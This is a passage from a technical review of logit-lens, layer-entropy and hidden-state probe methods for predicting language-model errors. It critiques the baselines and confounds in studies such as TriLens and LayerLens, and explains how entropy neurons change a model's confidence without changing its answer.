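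A lens result means something different for one block's output than for the full residual stream. On the full stream, the lens leaves out only the later layers, but on one block's output it also leaves out the embedding and every other block, which is nothing like a normal run. The normalisation also hides the size of the block's contribution. In the two-dimensional model used earlier, a block that adds (5, 2) decodes to " Paris" with a probability of 0.60, and so does a block that adds (0.05, 0.02), even though adding the second vector to the state (3, 4) would leave " Paris" in last place.

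*TriLens* accepts this and describes the readouts as preferences of an isolated output, which are useful for diagnosis but are not predictions of the next token. One of its controls supports that caution, because the isolated outputs were the better predictor despite being less meaningful. Replacing the two block entropies with the entropy of the stream between attention and the MLP, a state the model really passes through, lowered a linear classifier's mean AUROC from 0.878 to 0.833.

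*TriLens* runs the model over supplied text, and for two benchmarks, HaluEval and SQuAD2, it takes the labels from the dataset. A high AUROC on those two therefore doesn't establish that the detector catches the model's own mistakes.

### A trajectory score against the softmax probability

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, compared the softmax probability at the output with a trajectory score based on the correct next token's rank at each layer. It ran the logit lens on 2,500 texts with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B (28 layers) and GPT-2. The trajectory score gives most of the weight to the share of layers in which the token ranks in the top 10, and the rest to how steadily its rank improves and how early it enters the top 100.

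On 32,453 tokens, the trajectory score had an AUROC of 0.815 and the softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.778. Rathi doesn't give separate results for the two models. The token count matches that of the corpus without its computer code, counted once, so the figures probably describe Qwen3 alone.

This is weak evidence for a usable detector, because computing the score requires knowing the correct token, and anyone who knows it can check whether it ranks first at the last layer. Rathi also fitted the weights on the full corpus and describes no held-out test.

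Among tokens with a softmax probability of 0.4 to 0.6, the ordering reversed, with an AUROC of 0.837 for softmax and 0.601 for the trajectory. The softmax figure is suspiciously high, since a well-calibrated probability spread evenly over that range would have an AUROC of only about 0.57. Perhaps the softmax score, too, was the correct token's probability. Any score above 0.5 would then guarantee a right answer, because a token with that probability must rank first.

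Rathi also compares the layers at which different parts of speech "saturate". A token saturates at the first layer from which its rank stays exactly the same for five layers, and tokens that never saturate are assigned the last layer. In Qwen3, conjunctions saturated at layer 21.9 on average, determiners and prepositions at about 25, nouns and verbs at about 27, and proper nouns at 27.9. If the layer reported is the first of the five, no token can truly saturate after layer 24, so an average of 27.9 means that almost no proper nouns did. The averages therefore largely reflect how many tokens of each kind never saturated.

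The layer scores also partly reflect how often the model is right, because a token can stay at rank 1 for five layers much more easily than it can stay at rank 4,000. The correct word never ranked first at any layer for 81.4% of verbs, compared with 32.6% of determiners. Accepting synonyms lowered the figure for verbs only to 78.5%. Many of these misses aren't errors in the usual sense, since several verbs can often continue a sentence equally well.

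### What the curve adds to the final output

The model's final probability requires no extra computation, so a layer curve is worth computing only if it improves on that probability. The results in *LLM Microscope* are encouraging but incomplete. Entropy and cross-entropy at the last layer were the most important features in every model. Classifiers trained only on the earlier layers still beat classifiers trained only on the last one, but they used dozens of times as many inputs.

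*TriLens* compares its detector with two scores from the model's output, perplexity and average entropy, which reached an AUROC of at most 0.75. Its single-layer results include a tougher baseline, the residual-stream entropy at the last layer, which is the entropy of the model's own output. In Llama-3-8B, that entropy alone scored 0.834 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.886 for all 96 entropies. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the figures were 0.864 and 0.943. The other entropies therefore do seem to add something, but much less than the comparison with perplexity and average entropy suggests.

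The fairest test gives the baseline all the information available without access to the model's internal states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran such a test in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using hidden states at 70% of the model's depth. Their baseline combined the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities, and agreement among repeated answers. The two tasks were recalling cybersecurity identifiers without inventing any and answering multiple-choice questions.

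| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

Although the hidden state reached an AUROC of 0.944, adding it to the baseline raised the baseline's AUROC by only 0.002. Llama's gain of 0.060 on multiple choice shrank to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full written response. A large gain can reflect a poor baseline. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and repeated answers from both the baseline and the combined detector, the gain from hidden states grew even though the combined detector got worse.

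The same design works for lens curves. One classifier gets the output features, a second gets those features plus the curve, and the researcher compares the two classifiers on the same questions.

Some of those questions should come from a dataset that neither classifier trained on, because a classifier can learn quirks of a benchmark. When *TriLens* trained on one benchmark and tested on another, its mean AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.848. This is a fairly small loss, and the best competing method reached only 0.738. But all four benchmarks consist of questions and short answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong examples, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work on essays, code or a setting where errors are rare.

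### Prediction is not location

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, 90 of them correctly, and 100 hard ones, 30 of them correctly. At layer 20, the lens's entropy is 1 on every easy question and 3 on every hard one. Using this entropy to predict errors gives an AUROC of 0.81, because most of the wrong answers are to hard questions. Within each group the AUROC is 0.5, because every question has the same entropy. The entropy predicts errors only by separating hard questions from easy ones, and the model may not have decided on any answer at layer 20.

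In Gemma-2-9B, the single layer whose residual-stream entropy best predicted the label was layer 1 on HaluEval and layer 40 on TriviaQA (counting from 0). The model is unlikely to settle its answers at layer 1, so the entropy there more likely reflects a difference in wording between the two classes. *LLM Microscope* also reports that early layers predicted correctness about as well as late ones on TriviaQA.

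In written reasoning, a probe can also predict a wrong answer without locating the step where the reasoning fails. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. A probe on hidden states predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81, while eleven features of the visible text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The researchers also sampled many continuations from different points to identify the step after which the model could hardly ever recover, then tested whether probes could find it. No single probe found it more accurately than a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through the text. At 4 billion parameters, a probe trained specifically to find the step was less accurate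 than that rule in all ten runs.

The control is to compare right and wrong answers that are otherwise alike:

- **Match on difficulty.** Group questions by how often other models answer them correctly, and compute the AUROC within each group. In the example above, it would drop from 0.81 to 0.5.
- **Match on final confidence.** Pair each wrong answer with a right one that had nearly the same output probability. Whatever the layer still predicts is information that the output probability lacks.

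A statistical adjustment can replace matching. When Subhnil and colleagues removed the part of their probe's score that difficulty, length and similar variables could explain, its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.73. In this version of the test, most problems appeared in both the training and the test data. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies a model that runs the same layers several times, instead adds the state at the end of the prompt to the baseline. That state should capture much of a question's difficulty because the model hasn't yet begun to answer. Adding further hidden states still raised the AUROC from 0.709 to 0.758, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.008 to 0.089.

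Matching on confidence can also remove a real effect. If layer 20 causes an error by lowering the model's confidence, answers with equal final confidence will tend to have similar scores at layer 20. A feature that still predicts errors under both controls is only correlated with them, and showing that its layer causes them requires an intervention such as patching.

### Changing confidence without changing the answer

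Some neurons change the entropy of a model's output without changing its answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied these "entropy neurons" in the last MLP of several models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. The neurons have large output weights but write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional residual stream.

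Writing there has almost no direct effect on any logit, but it makes the final state longer, so the final normalisation divides everything by a larger number. If the state's length doubles, every logit halves, ignoring any constant the normalisation adds. With two candidates, a logit lead of 4 shrinks to 2. The leading token still ranks first, but its probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value, once letting the normalisation scale adjust and once holding it fixed. For ordinary neurons, the effect on the model's loss was about the same in both cases. For the entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect. Direct logit attribution also holds the scale fixed, so it would attribute almost nothing to them.

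One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small lowers the model's confidence in its predictions. The researchers gave the model 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-half average, the output entropy fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron's activity slightly increased the loss when the model was right and reduced it when the model was confidently wrong.

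A classifier could predict errors from the entropy that such a neuron adds in the last layer, even if the model had settled on its answer many layers earlier. Because the neuron shrinks all the logits together, it changes the answer's probability and margin as well as the entropy, but not the answer's rank. When entropy rises near the end of a curve, the rank shows whether the answer changed or only the model's confidence in it.
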